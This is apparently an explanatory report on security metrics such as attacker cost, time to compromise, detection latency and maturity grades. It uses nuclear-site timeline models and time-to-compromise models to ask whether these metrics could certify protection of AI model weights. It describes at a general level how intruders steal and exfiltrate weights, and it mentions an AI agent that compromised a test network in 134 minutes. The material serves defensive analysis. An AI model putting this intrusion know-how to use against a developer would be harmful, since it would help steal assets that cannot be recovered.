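# Measuring Security Strength: Attacker Cost, Detection Time and Maturity Scores, and Whether They Can Certify Protection of AI Model Weights

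## What a security metric measures and what would make it valid

A security metric is a number or grade meant to indicate how well a computer system, or the organisation that runs it, resists attack. Common examples are the share of a company's computers with the latest software updates, the number of days a hired team needs to break in, and the tier a security programme reaches on a scale from 1 to 5. The term has no agreed definition. A workable one, from *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (Kunz, Haas and colleagues, 2026), is a reproducible procedure that starts from observable features of a product and produces a value for one aspect of its security.

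People want security metrics because they cannot see security directly. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure. *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (Schneier on Security, 2016) centres on this asymmetry. An insurer has to price a policy without having tried to break in, a regulator has to decide whether a company has done enough, and the public has to rely on what others tell them.

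Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of their time, have a further reason because they cannot recall stolen model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are a developer's most valuable asset, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The developer cannot cancel the copy as a bank cancels a stolen card, so it needs to know whether its protection is good enough before a breach. RAND, an American research institute, argued in 2024 that developers and policymakers need a shared language for threats and security outcomes, and it proposed five security levels for weights. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the attackers RAND considered range from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations. In this report, a state attacker is a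 government hacking or intelligence operation, or a group working for one.

### The path of an intrusion

Intruders seldom start on the machine that holds what they want. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) describes many models in which an attacker begins in some initial state and exploits one weakness after another until reaching a goal state. An attacker stealing weights goes through four stages: getting in, spreading to other machines, reaching the weights, and copying them out.

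Entry means gaining control of one computer or account inside the organisation. Pendleton and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary computer that faces twelve attacks, six of which succeed. One works because the user clicks a malicious link, another because the attacker guesses a password, and a third because nobody has installed the fix for a known flaw. Two more use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. The sixth exploits an exposed cryptographic key. Security controls, which are individual protective measures such as a login check, a patching rule or a guarded door, stop the other six. Multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, is a control aimed at this stage because it prevents an attacker from opening an account with a guessed password alone.

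The intruder spreads from the first machine to others, collecting passwords and access rights until one of these gives access to a server or account with permission to read the weights. Copying the weights out then takes time because the files are large and some networks have an egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave.

An employee with legitimate access to the weights can skip the stages of breaking in and spreading. Pendleton and colleagues left insiders out of their survey because they found no well-defined metrics for measuring them. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that RAND identified 38 distinct routes to the weights and sorted them into nine categories. The first two categories are running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials.

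Measures of time and cost cover parts of this path. Time to compromise is how long an attacker of stated skill needs to reach a stated goal, and attacker cost is the money, labour and equipment needed to reach it. Breakout time covers only the move from the first compromised machine to another. Detection latency runs from the intruder's first action until the defender notices it, and response time runs from then until the defender stops the intruder. Incident investigators usually report dwell time, which is how long an intruder was present before anyone detected it.

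### Effort, practices and outcomes

Some metrics measure the attacker's effort. A common example is a company that hires a red team, testers who play the part of attackers, and records how many person-days the team needs to get in. The company must record this deliberately, because an ordinary penetration test produces a list of weaknesses and no number, as Iannacone and Bridges (2019) point out in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*. Researchers can also calculate effort, for example by counting the guesses that a particular cracking program needs to recover a password.

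A second family of metrics records what the defender does. The most familiar is the percentage of computers with up-to-date patches, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls an implementation measure in *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024). Such measures suit automation. Kunz and colleagues write each one as a short program that checks a property of a named resource, such as whether a storage system encrypts its data, against a target value. These checks establish something close to what Jansen (2009), in *Directions in Security Metrics Research*, calls correctness, meaning that a protective mechanism does what its specification requires. Jansen separates correctness from effectiveness, the mechanism's strength against an actual attack. A company can score 100% on correctness and still know little about effectiveness.

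The third family of metrics measures outcomes, such as breaches, infections and losses. The usual example is the incident rate, the fraction of computers that an attacker or malware compromises at least once in a given period. The encounter rate also counts computers on which every attempt failed. Microsoft reported that 21.2% of the computers sending it data encountered malware in 2013 and 19.2% in 2014, and that far fewer became infected.

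A defender can count only the security outcomes it notices. Pendleton and colleagues write the true state of a network at time *t* as *S*(*t*), a list with a 1 for every compromised computer and a 0 for every clean one, and the defender's view of that state as *O*(*t*). The two differ whenever a detector raises a false alarm or misses an intruder. Even an accurate count can have several explanations. In Jansen's example, if antivirus software reports more viruses than before, attacks may have increased, the software may have improved, or some other control may have begun to fail.

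### How many metrics exist, and how researchers sort them

Kunz and colleagues cite a mapping study by Morrison and colleagues that found 346 metrics in 63 papers on software security alone. Pendleton and colleagues group metrics by cause and effect into four classes, which cover threats, vulnerabilities, defences and situations. Situations are the results of encounters between attackers and defenders, and they arise when particular threats meet systems with particular vulnerabilities and defences. For each class, Pendleton and colleagues list existing metrics alongside the ones they would like to have.

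| Class in Pendleton and colleagues | An existing metric | A metric they want and lack |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Days from a flaw's disclosure to its repair | How likely an attacker is to exploit each flaw from now on |
| Defences | Red-team effort needed to penetrate the system | Resistance to attacks nobody has seen yet |
| Threats | Number of zero-days an attacker needs to reach a target | The combined power of a multi-stage attack |
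| Situations | Incident rate; delay in detecting an incident | A forecast of how often incidents will occur |

The classes only partly match the division into effort, practices and outcomes. Red-team effort, for instance, counts as a defence metric here although it records an attacker's work. The right-hand column is more telling, because a buyer, insurer or regulator would mostly want the entries there. Pendleton and colleagues agree with Shari Lawrence Pfleeger's earlier observation that the metrics in the literature tend to follow "what can be easily measured" rather than what needs measuring.

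### Conditions for a valid metric

A security metric is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Kunz and colleagues report that Savola surveyed experts and arrived at correctness, measurability and meaningfulness as general criteria. A metric meant to certify protection against a particular class of attacker has to meet more specific conditions.

A security metric needs a defined attacker and a defined goal. "Five person-days to break in" means little unless we know who the attackers were and what they were after. Pendleton and colleagues make the same point about passwords, since different cracking programs can give very different results. They also note that red-team effort can be used to compare two systems only if the same team attacks both. The mix of attacks matters too. Iannacone and Bridges describe a 1998 evaluation in which the US defence research agency DARPA tested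 intrusion detectors on simulated traffic containing 32 types of attack. Critics later objected that conspicuous, low-impact attacks made up a large proportion of the set and so weighed heavily in the scores. A detector could therefore score well and still miss an attacker who quietly steals a single file.

Different assessors also have to reach the same answer. Jansen calls a result reproducible if competent evaluators get it independently, and repeatable if the same evaluators get it again. Penetration tests sometimes don't meet these standards because their results depend on the tester's talent and experience. If one team grades a network at level 2 and another grades it at level 4, the grade depends on who assessed the network as well as on the network itself.

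Perfect agreement on a score would not show that better scores go with fewer breaches. That is a question of predictive validity, or how well a score forecasts the outcome it is supposed to stand for. Vilhelm Verendel reviewed 90 models and metrics from 1981 to 2008 in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) and found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Adam Shostack objected in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that Verendel had applied too strict a test by asking whether numbers can represent security correctly. He argued that no number represents health correctly either, yet many aspects of health can be usefully measured.

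That seems right, but the comparison with medicine also shows a weakness in many security metrics. Pendleton and colleagues, who make the same comparison, stress that doctors measure glucose because research first established that it reflects something about a patient's health. Security metrics often lack that prior research. For example, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates the severity of software flaws, but Pendleton and colleagues cite work by Allodi and Massacci in which patching a flaw solely because of its high score did no better than patching at random.

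The last condition, stability when attackers adapt, has no real counterpart in routine blood tests. Attackers once commonly injected their own code into a running program. Defenders responded with a rule that a region of memory may accept new data or run as code, but not both at the same time. Attackers then switched to combining fragments of code already in the program. A metric that tracked the percentage of machines with this rule switched on would have stayed at 100% even as the rule protected them less. Jansen expects most assessments to overstate protection as they age, because people find more ways into a system the longer they study it. A score therefore needs a date, and comparisons between years have to allow for changes in attackers as well as defences.

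### Grades and quantities

Security scores often look like numbers but can't be added or divided like them. Many are ordinal, meaning that they give only an order. Level 3 is above level 2, but the scale doesn't show how far above. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so its values can be added and divided. Days, dollars and incident counts are ratio quantities, so ten days is twice five days. Schroeder and colleagues do not call ordinal grading measurement. They note that when an assessor places an organisation at "level 3", the 3 stands for a set of qualities and has no numerical value.

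An ordinal scale fixes only the order of its levels, so a ranking based on average levels can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose that company A earns levels 1 and 4 in two areas of security and company B earns level 3 in both. A averages 2.5 and B averages 3, so B ranks higher. If the five levels are instead numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, A averages 4.5 and B averages 4, so A ranks higher even though neither company has changed.

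Ratio quantities pose their own problem because security rarely adds up the way weight does. Pendleton and colleagues define a new detection tool's contribution as the share of all attacks that it catches and the existing tools miss. If one tool catches 60 of 100 attacks and a second catches 50, including 45 that the first also catches, the second contributes 5% and the pair catches 65. Jansen notes that two systems, each judged secure, can even become insecure when someone connects them.

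A ratio scale does not by itself make a metric valid. A cost in dollars may be based on a guess, and a three-level grade may still sort organisations well by breach risk. Even a sound metric hides variation when it is reported as a single figure. Pendleton and colleagues cite a study which found that zero-day attacks ran for between 19 and 900 days before the flaw became public, with a median of 240 days and a mean of 312. They conclude that analysts should often treat security metrics as random variables and describe the whole distribution. For model weights, the fastest intrusions and slowest detections matter more than the typical ones, because a thief needs to succeed only once.

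## Theory: delay must exceed detection plus response time

Engineers who protect nuclear sites combine these time measures in a theory usually called adversary timeline analysis, much of which comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In this theory, the defense succeeds if the attackers need more time to finish than the defenders need to detect and reach them. The analysis produces a probability of stopping a specified attacker, which is the kind of figure a certificate for model weights would need.

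### The timeline and the critical detection point

An analyst breaks an attack into tasks, such as climbing a fence, crossing a yard and cutting through a door, then assigns each task a duration and each sensor along the way a probability of detecting the intruder. Osborn (2020), in *Physical Security Modeling*, follows an attack on an imaginary nuclear plant second by second. A truck crosses the fence at 5 seconds and triggers the first detection, but the guards are not notified until 125 seconds. The attackers set off a bomb at 204 seconds and break into a control room at 284. The guards also arrive at 284 seconds, one second before the sabotage, and would have lost if they had taken two seconds longer.

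This analysis counts delay only after detection. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2024) give the rule as "There is no delay without detection." *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) explains that guards cannot respond to an intruder nobody has detected, so the intruder can in theory spend unlimited time on every task. A wall in front of the first sensor may deter some attackers and will take the others effort to get past, but it does not improve the chance of catching them in the act.

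*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) gives an example in which a saboteur needs 10.6 minutes to get from outside the boundary fence to a vital component. The first sensor, a camera, picks up movement only halfway across the open ground inside the fence, so the calculation excludes the three minutes before that point and counts only the remaining 7.6.

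Detection can also come too late. The critical detection point is the last point at which detection still leaves the guards enough time to respond. To find it by hand, an analyst works backwards from the end of the attack, adding up task times until the total just exceeds the guards' response time. Only sensors at or before that point count toward the chance of interruption. If two such sensors miss 50% and 20% of intruders, the chance that both miss is 10%, so the chance of interruption is 90%.

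Attackers can make the same calculation, so Rivera and colleagues expect a well-prepared team to move stealthily until the critical detection point and as fast as possible after it, when an alarm would come too late to stop them. In a theft of model weights, that point would be the last moment at which the developer could detect the intruder and still cut the connection before the copy was complete.

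Guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight, so Sandia's analysts multiply the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralisation, which is the chance that the guards then kill, capture or drive off the attackers. A regulator can set a minimum for this product against a design basis threat, a defined attacker that the site must be able to withstand. Osborn gives 85% as an example.

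### The interruption formula

The manual method treats every duration as exactly known. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, a method that lets the times vary and was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. The table defines its symbols and gives values for an example with two sensors. A standard deviation measures how widely a time spreads around its mean.

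| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *d*ᵢ | Probability that sensor *i* detects an intruder whom earlier sensors missed | *d*₁ = 0.5, *d*₂ = 0.9 |
| *c* | Probability that news of a detection reaches the guards | 1 |
| *a*ᵢ | Probability of an alarm from sensor *i*, equal to *d*ᵢ × *c* | *a*₁ = 0.5, *a*₂ = 0.9 |
| *m*ᵢ | Mean time the intruder still needs on passing sensor *i* | *m*₁ = 8 min, *m*₂ = 4 min |
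| *s*ᵢ | Standard deviation of that time | *s*₁ = 2.4 min, *s*₂ = 1.2 min |
| *g* | Mean time the guards need to respond | 5 min |
| *u* | Standard deviation of the guards' time | 1.5 min |
| *q*ᵢ | Probability that the guards arrive in time after an alarm from sensor *i* | worked out below |
| *I* | Probability of interruption | worked out below |

Each standard deviation is 30% of its mean, roughly the default in Sandia's spreadsheet version of the method, according to *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005).

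Bennett's method assumes that all the times follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that they vary independently. The guards' margin, which is the intruder's remaining time minus the response time, then follows a bell curve too. The guards arrive in time whenever the margin is above zero, so

*q*ᵢ = Φ[(*m*ᵢ − *g*) / √(*s*ᵢ² + *u*²)]

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*. The probability of interruption adds up the separate ways in which the guards can succeed:

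*I* = *a*₁*q*₁ + (1 − *a*₁)*a*₂*q*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)*a*₃*q*₃ + …

Each term covers the case in which one particular sensor raises the first alarm. Only one sensor can be first, so the probabilities add.

In the example, an intruder passing sensor one has 8 minutes of work left and the guards need 5, so their average margin is 3 minutes. The standard deviation of the margin is √(2.4² + 1.5²), or 2.83 minutes, so *q*₁ = Φ(1.06) = 0.855. At sensor two, the average margin is −1 minute and the standard deviation is 1.92 minutes, so *q*₂ = Φ(−0.52) = 0.301. The two sensors together detect 95% of intruders, but the probability of interruption is only 0.5 × 0.855 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.301, or about 0.56.

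Suppose a single barrier accounts for 2 of the 4 minutes between the sensors, and the site moves that barrier. The intruder does the same work in the same total time, but the result changes a good deal.

| Position of the barrier | Time left at sensor one | Time left at sensor two | Interruption by the manual method | Interruption by Bennett's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sensor one | 6 min | 4 min | 0.50 | 0.47 |
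| Between the sensors | 8 min | 4 min | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| After sensor two | 8 min | 6 min | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The manual method uses only the mean times here, so its result jumps from 0.50 to 0.95 when sensor two falls before the critical detection point. The result from Bennett's method changes more gradually because the method accounts for guards who are sometimes slow and intruders who are sometimes quick.

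In Bennett and Sasser's example, a saboteur passes three sensors and the guards take an average of 4 minutes to respond, which gives them a 0.35 chance of interrupting the sabotage. The last sensor, on the door of the room with the vital component, detects 97% of the intruders who reach it, but they then need only six more seconds to finish. With that sensor alone, the guards' chance would be about 1 in 10¹⁸. Raising the first sensor's detection rate from 30% to 80% increases the chance of interruption to 0.75. Halving the response time to 2 minutes, with the original sensors, increases it to 0.91, because the guards can then usually arrive in time after an alarm at the middle sensor, when the saboteur still needs 3.6 minutes.

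These figures all describe a single path. Bennett warned that the method is only as useful as the analyst's choice of attack sequences and the data behind them. Sandia later wrote software, including a program called ATLAS, to search for the worst path. The analyst represents the site as layers of protection around the target, and the program uses a library of methods for defeating each barrier, which gives a time and a detection probability for each method. It then lists the paths on which guards are least likely to interrupt the intruder.

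### Where the delay figures come from

Delay times for physical barriers come largely from timed tests, in which testers attack a wall, fence or door with a chosen set of tools while someone records how long each step takes. The International Atomic Energy Agency's current guidance, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025), includes sample test plans for measuring fence delay and response time.

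The formulas rely on little data. Rivera and colleagues report that budgets and schedules often limit a test to six repetitions or fewer, and that many tests have only one, two or three. Testers also get faster with practice, whereas a real attacker usually has one attempt. In Rivera and colleagues' data for the first barrier, three runs of one task took 75, 64 and 61 seconds, and three runs of the next took 113, 106 and 100. These times are consistent with learning, though three runs per task are too few to establish it. Such tests also had no standard protocol, and old reports seldom make clear how skilled the testers were.

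Analysts have traditionally used pessimistic estimates of how long attackers take. One convention is to halve the average time for a task to represent an expert attacker. But the pessimism can accumulate when an attack is divided into more tasks. Blowing a hole in a wall can count as one task or as six, from placing the charge to clearing the rubble, and six pessimistic estimates may add up to much less time than one pessimistic estimate for the whole job. Two analysts can therefore get different timelines for the same attack.

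Rivera and colleagues tried to base the estimates on statistics. They used real test data for seven barriers that required 28 tasks in all, with one to twelve runs per task. They assumed that each task's duration followed a lognormal distribution, which, unlike a bell curve, excludes negative values. They then used Bayesian statistics, which start with a broad range of plausible values and narrow it as data come in, and simulated the total time.

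The traditional sum of averages was 3,227 seconds, or about 54 minutes, and adding or subtracting half gave a range of 1,614 to 4,841 seconds. The new method gave a median of 3,453 seconds, with 95% of the probability between 2,295 and 14,311. A defender cares mostly about the lower end, which was 681 seconds higher under the new method. The higher figure may well be right, because the old lower limit assumes that all 28 tasks go unusually fast. But it holds only for attackers who resemble the testers, and Rivera and colleagues doubt that anyone can now recover the testers' skill level from past reports. A laboratory with decades of barrier tests may therefore be unable to say which class of attacker its numbers describe, and a company with no such tests is in a much weaker position.

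### Schwartau's version for computer networks

The security writer Winn Schwartau carried the idea over to computer networks in 1999 under the name time-based security. Schwartau calls an environment secure if

*P* > *D* + *R*

where *P* (protection time), *D* (detection time) and *R* (reaction time) correspond to time to compromise, detection latency and response time. Subtracting *D* from both sides gives *P* − *D* > *R*, which is the nuclear engineers' condition again: the work left to the intruder at detection must take longer than the response.

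Schwartau then concedes that nobody knows *P* for a network. Administrators misconfigure products or forget to switch them back on after maintenance, new flaws appear all the time, and a test only measures the network as it was during the test. He therefore sets *P* to zero and calls the sum of *D* and *R* the exposure time. For example, a jeweller's plate-glass window won't stop a thief with a hammer. If the alarm goes off within a second and the police take two minutes to arrive, the exposure time is up to 121 seconds, and the shop can lose whatever the thief can grab in that time.

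Schwartau supposes a network with a detector that recognises an attack in 10 seconds. Notifying someone takes 2 minutes, getting that person to a keyboard takes 5 and fixing the problem takes 2, so the exposure time is 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He considers these times optimistic. Notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, the length of time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

When *P* is zero, no network can satisfy the inequality, because detection and reaction always take some time. The sum of those two times then measures how long an attacker can work undisturbed. For model weights, the practical question is how much of the file the attacker can copy out in that time, which depends on any egress limit.

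Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, turned Schwartau's idea into a mathematical game. An attacker and a defender compete for control of a computer system. The attacker strikes at regular intervals, the defender checks the system at regular intervals, and a check reveals an attack only once the attack has succeeded. The defender then needs some time to confirm the compromise and some more to reset the system to a safe state. When the defender checks often enough, the share of time for which the defender holds the system is

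1 − (half the checking interval + detection time + reaction time) / (interval between attacks)

Suppose the attacker strikes every 100 days and the defender checks every 20, with detection and reaction taking 5 days each. After each takeover, the attacker holds the system for an average of 10 days until the next check and another 10 during detection and reaction, so the defender holds it 80% of the time. Protection time does not appear in the formula, so this share is the same whether each attack takes one day or ten. A slower attack delays the takeover but does not change how long the attacker then keeps control, on average. Farhang and Grossklags conclude that a defender who checks this often should concentrate on detection and reaction.

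That conclusion depends on what the players are competing for. In the game, a reset restores the defender's full control, so a defender who loses control for 20 days out of 100 loses a fifth of the value at stake. Someone stealing model weights needs control only once, for long enough to copy them, and a reset afterwards cannot undo the theft. Protection time matters a great deal against such theft, because a slower attack gives the defender more chances to notice it before the copy is complete.

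### Joining cyber and physical timelines

Alarms, cameras and electronic locks run on computer networks, so an intruder may be able to switch them off before arriving. Gordon and Wyss modelled this at Sandia by setting a sensor's detection probability, or a barrier's delay, to zero after a successful hack and recalculating the chance of interruption. In their preferred version, the system fails only if the hack succeeds and the weakened physical protection then fails too.

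In the two-sensor example, a hacker who disables sensor one cuts the chance of interruption from 0.56 to 0.27. By Gordon and Wyss's formula, hacking first gives the attacker better odds than a purely physical attack only if the network's defences stop fewer than about 40% of hacking attempts. Gordon and Wyss found the same general pattern and argued that a site should keep its physical and computer security in balance. But they chose the probabilities for the network arbitrarily, and their formula counts a failed hack as a win for the defender, even though a patient attacker could try again.

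*Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*, by MacDonald, Clements and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a prototype called PACRAT (Physical and Cyber Risk Analysis Tool) that puts physical and cyber protections on one map. A location on the map can be a room or a level of access to a network. Safeguards sit on the links between locations, and each has a delay and a detection probability for a stealthy attacker and another pair for a fast one. The simulated intruder is stealthy until detected and then hurries. Reaching some locations changes the rest of the map. For example, an intruder who reaches the access-control server can open every password-controlled lock in the building. The program simulates the attack many times and shows which routes succeed most often. Starting the intruder further inside gives a rough model of an insider.

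Using the prototype, MacDonald and colleagues found that one site was much more secure than its operators believed, because it kept its alarm system separate from its access-control system. The paper's sample values for computer safeguards, however, are clearly placeholders, and it labels them notional. Two-factor authentication, a firewall and a network access check all have a detection probability of 0.25 and identical delays. Those delays are twice as long in speed mode as in stealth mode, although speed mode is supposed to take the fastest option available. MacDonald and colleagues say that data on detection and delay are not widely available for computer safeguards, and they list measuring both as future work.

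### How well the theory transfers to model weights

Missing data might be a temporary problem. Some of the other difficulties come from differences between buildings and networks.

An analyst can walk round a building and list every wall, door and window, but the routes through a large company's network change whenever someone adds a supplier, an application or an account. MacDonald and colleagues accept that their tool cannot include every route and connected system. Because a site is only as secure as its worst path, leaving paths out can overstate the calculated protection but never understate it.

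Delay is also less stable in software than in physical barriers. A steel door that took ten minutes to cut last year will take about ten minutes this year with the same tools. But a login system may resist attack for months and then fail in seconds once someone finds a zero-day, and every company that uses the same product loses its delay at the same time. The months the attacker spent finding the flaw do not count as delay under the nuclear engineers' rule, because the attacker can do that work on a private copy of the software, where the defender's sensors cannot detect it.

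The formula also assumes that each sensor detects intruders independently of the others. Under that assumption, two sensors that each catch 90% of intruders would together catch 99%. Suppose instead that one intruder in ten knows how to evade both sensors, and that both catch everyone else. Each sensor still catches 90%, but together they also catch only 90%, and they never catch the skilled tenth. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge such common causes as exceptions. On a network they may be the normal case, since an intruder using an employee's stolen password can look legitimate to several detectors at once. An average detection rate is least informative about skilled intruders, the group that a certificate against state attackers would have to cover.

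Finally, stolen nuclear material has to leave the site physically. Bennett and Sasser work through a theft in which the thief passes three sensors on the way in and two more on the way out, and the guards can still stop the thief during the escape. Even if the thief gets away, a state can search for the material and take it back. A thief who copies weights needs no escape route, and once the copy is complete, the defenders can no longer stop the theft or take the weights back.

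Defenders of the approach can answer that it is useful even without accurate probabilities, because the inequality still shows which of the three times to improve. In the two-sensor example, making sensor two perfect raises the chance of interruption only from 0.56 to 0.58, while taking a minute off the guards' mean response raises it to 0.69. A developer might likewise find that another detector is pointless as long as nobody answers alarms at night. Schwartau similarly advises organisations to measure their detection and reaction times before they buy more protection, and to agree in advance how to respond to each kind of alarm, so that the person on duty can act without waiting for permission.

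This is a good argument for using the theory in design, but a much weaker one for using it in certification. Rivera and colleagues think that software based on single estimates ranks paths of similar length reasonably well, but they tell analysts to treat its probabilities with considerable scepticism, even for nuclear sites. A developer choosing between a faster response team and a better detector may need only the ranking, but a regulator who requires an 85% chance of stopping a state attacker needs the probability itself. That requires delay and detection figures measured against such attackers.

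## Theory: models of attacker cost and time to compromise

A company cannot hire a state attacker and time the break-in, so researchers have tried to calculate how long an attack would take or how much it would cost.

### Attacker effort in place of operating time

Engineers define the reliability of a machine or program as the probability that it runs for a given time without failing. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed treating a security breach as a kind of failure and measuring it in a similar way. They were dissatisfied with the security grades of the time, such as those in the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", which reflected the safeguards in a system's design. A higher grade did not guarantee that a system would withstand attacks better.

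Operating time does not carry over to security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach however weak it is. Littlewood and colleagues replaced it with the effort an attacker spends, which can include money, hours and skill. Effort also covers work that the defender never sees, such as practising on another copy of the system, and attacks that take almost no time, such as offering a bribe. If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is

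*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*)

which is the probability that the system withstands an attacker who spends effort *e*. The simplest version assumes that each extra hour of effort is as likely to succeed as the last. Then *R*(*e*) = exp(−*e*/*μ*), where *μ* is the mean effort to a breach. With a mean of 20 person-days, an attacker who spends only 5 still succeeds 22% of the time, and one who spends 40 succeeds 86% of the time.

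Littlewood and colleagues doubted that an attacker's chance of success stays constant. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, which lowers the chance as they go on, but they also learn about the system, which raises it. Nobody knew whether the two effects cancelled out. A constant chance also implies that a hundred attackers who spend one day each are as dangerous as one attacker who spends a hundred days. That seems wrong for model weights, since a hundred amateurs would mostly repeat the same attempts.

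A more basic difficulty is that attackers invent new attacks, so it may be impossible to list every attack in the way an engineer can, in principle, list every input a program might receive. Littlewood and colleagues therefore advised starting with systems that need only modest security, because only those suffer enough breaches to study. They pointed out that reliability engineers had had little success in evaluating software that must almost never fail. A developer guarding weights against states has the same kind of problem, because its security must almost never fail. Littlewood and colleagues admitted that they were far from a theory that could assign numbers to particular systems, and suggested controlled experiments with "tame" attackers. *On measurement of operational security*, by Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, describes a pilot experiment of this kind.

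### Cost to break

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) measured effort in money. A system's cost to break is the lowest expected cost, for anyone, of finding and exploiting a flaw in it. Schechter proposed estimating this cost from market prices. Suppose a software company offers $50,000 for a working exploit (a method or program that takes advantage of a flaw) for a rival's product. If someone sells it one, the product's cost to break is at most $50,000, because a criminal could have bought the same exploit at that price.

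The company offers $50,000 for each flaw reported to it and fixes those flaws until the reports stop. It can then claim that breaking its own product costs at least $50,000. Starting with a small reward and raising it slowly saves money, because a tester who holds out for a higher price risks losing the reward to someone else.

The upper limit is more convincing because somebody has produced an exploit. The lower limit depends on the assumption that anyone able to find a flaw for less than the reward would look for it and report it, but someone who finds flaws for an intelligence agency won't claim the reward. The method also covers only the price of flaws in a product, and a thief trying to steal model weights may be able to get in by tricking an employee.

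### Calculated time to compromise

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, calculated time to compromise instead. The researchers, at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, wanted to know how much a set of improvements had helped a small industrial control system. Their model covers one component at a time, such as a server, and allows for three situations.

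- The attacker already has an exploit for one of the component's known flaws. The break-in then takes *t*₁, which McQueen and colleagues set at one working day.
- The component has known flaws, but the attacker has to find or write an exploit. This takes *t*₂, which is 5.8 days for each flaw the attacker tries.
- The attacker cannot use any known flaw and has to find a new one or wait for one to appear, which takes *t*₃.

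The expected time to compromise is the average of the three, weighted by how likely each situation is:

*T* = *t*₁*P* + *t*₂(1 − *P*)(1 − *u*) + *t*₃(1 − *P*)*u*

Here *u* is the probability that the attacker can't exploit any of the known flaws, and *P* is the probability that the attacker has an exploit ready. The model sets *P* = 1 − exp(−*vm*/*k*), where *v* is the number of known flaws in the component, *m* is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and *k* is 9,447, the number of flaws in a public database at the time. The attacker's skill determines *m* and the share of flaws the attacker can exploit.

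The table gives the results for the most vulnerable component, which had 19 known flaws before the improvements and 11 afterwards. The last column shows a hypothetical case.

| Attacker class | Exploits ready | Share of flaws exploitable | Days with 19 known flaws | Days with 11 known flaws | Days with no known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 150 | 30% | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
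| Intermediate | 250 | 55% | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 450 | 100% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

With 11 known flaws, the probability that an expert has an exploit ready is 0.41, and the attack then takes 1 day. Otherwise the expert needs 5.8 days to write an exploit, so the expected time is 0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 5.8, or 3.8 days. With no known flaws, the expert has to wait for a new flaw to appear. In the model, one appears every 30.4 days and the attacker arrives halfway through the interval, so the wait is 15.2 days and writing the exploit takes another 5.8, for a total of 21 days.

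The improvements cut the number of serious vulnerabilities that a scanner found across the whole system by 86%, from 154 to 21, but delayed an expert attacker by less than a day. Counting flaws can therefore give a misleading picture of security, and this conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact inputs.

The number of days does depend on the model's inputs. McQueen and colleagues say they chose the one-day figure "somewhat arbitrarily". It lies between the roughly four hours that pairs of attackers took in an experiment and the few days that an expert said it takes to prepare an attack. The novice's 50 exploits come from a free hacking toolkit, and the larger numbers for more skilled attackers are based on the assumption that the supply of exploits grows exponentially with skill. The percentages come from one team member's judgements about which attackers could exploit each of 20 sample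 flaws. The model also assumes that exploits are spread evenly across all known flaws, which McQueen and colleagues say is incorrect.

The expert's 21 days in the last column would be the same for any fully patched machine, whether it is an office printer or a server built to hold secrets. The model doesn't account for any protection beyond removing known flaws, so it is of little use for measuring defences against a state.

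The results also become outdated quickly. If writing an exploit took one day instead of 5.8, an expert would need one day with either 19 or 11 known flaws, so the improvements would no longer help. Even one day now looks slow for some targets. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), an AI agent compromised an entire test network in 134 minutes.

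McQueen and colleagues soon combined these component times into what they called a compromise graph. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) explains that the graph's points are stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to damage, and each link is labeled with the expected time to get from one stage to the next. The system's time to compromise is the total time along the fastest path, and an analyst can recalculate it with and without a defense such as a firewall.

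Leversage and Byres (2008), in *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise*, adapted the method for managers comparing security products, with the burglary ratings of safes in mind, which state how long a safe resists a break-in. Their method divides a network into zones, models the attacker's route through them with mathematics from studies of predators, and produces a range for the mean time to compromise. It distinguishes three levels of attacker skill. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt report in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* that Leversage and Byres used the average number of flaws per machine in each zone and added a factor for how often staff review the rules on who may connect to what.

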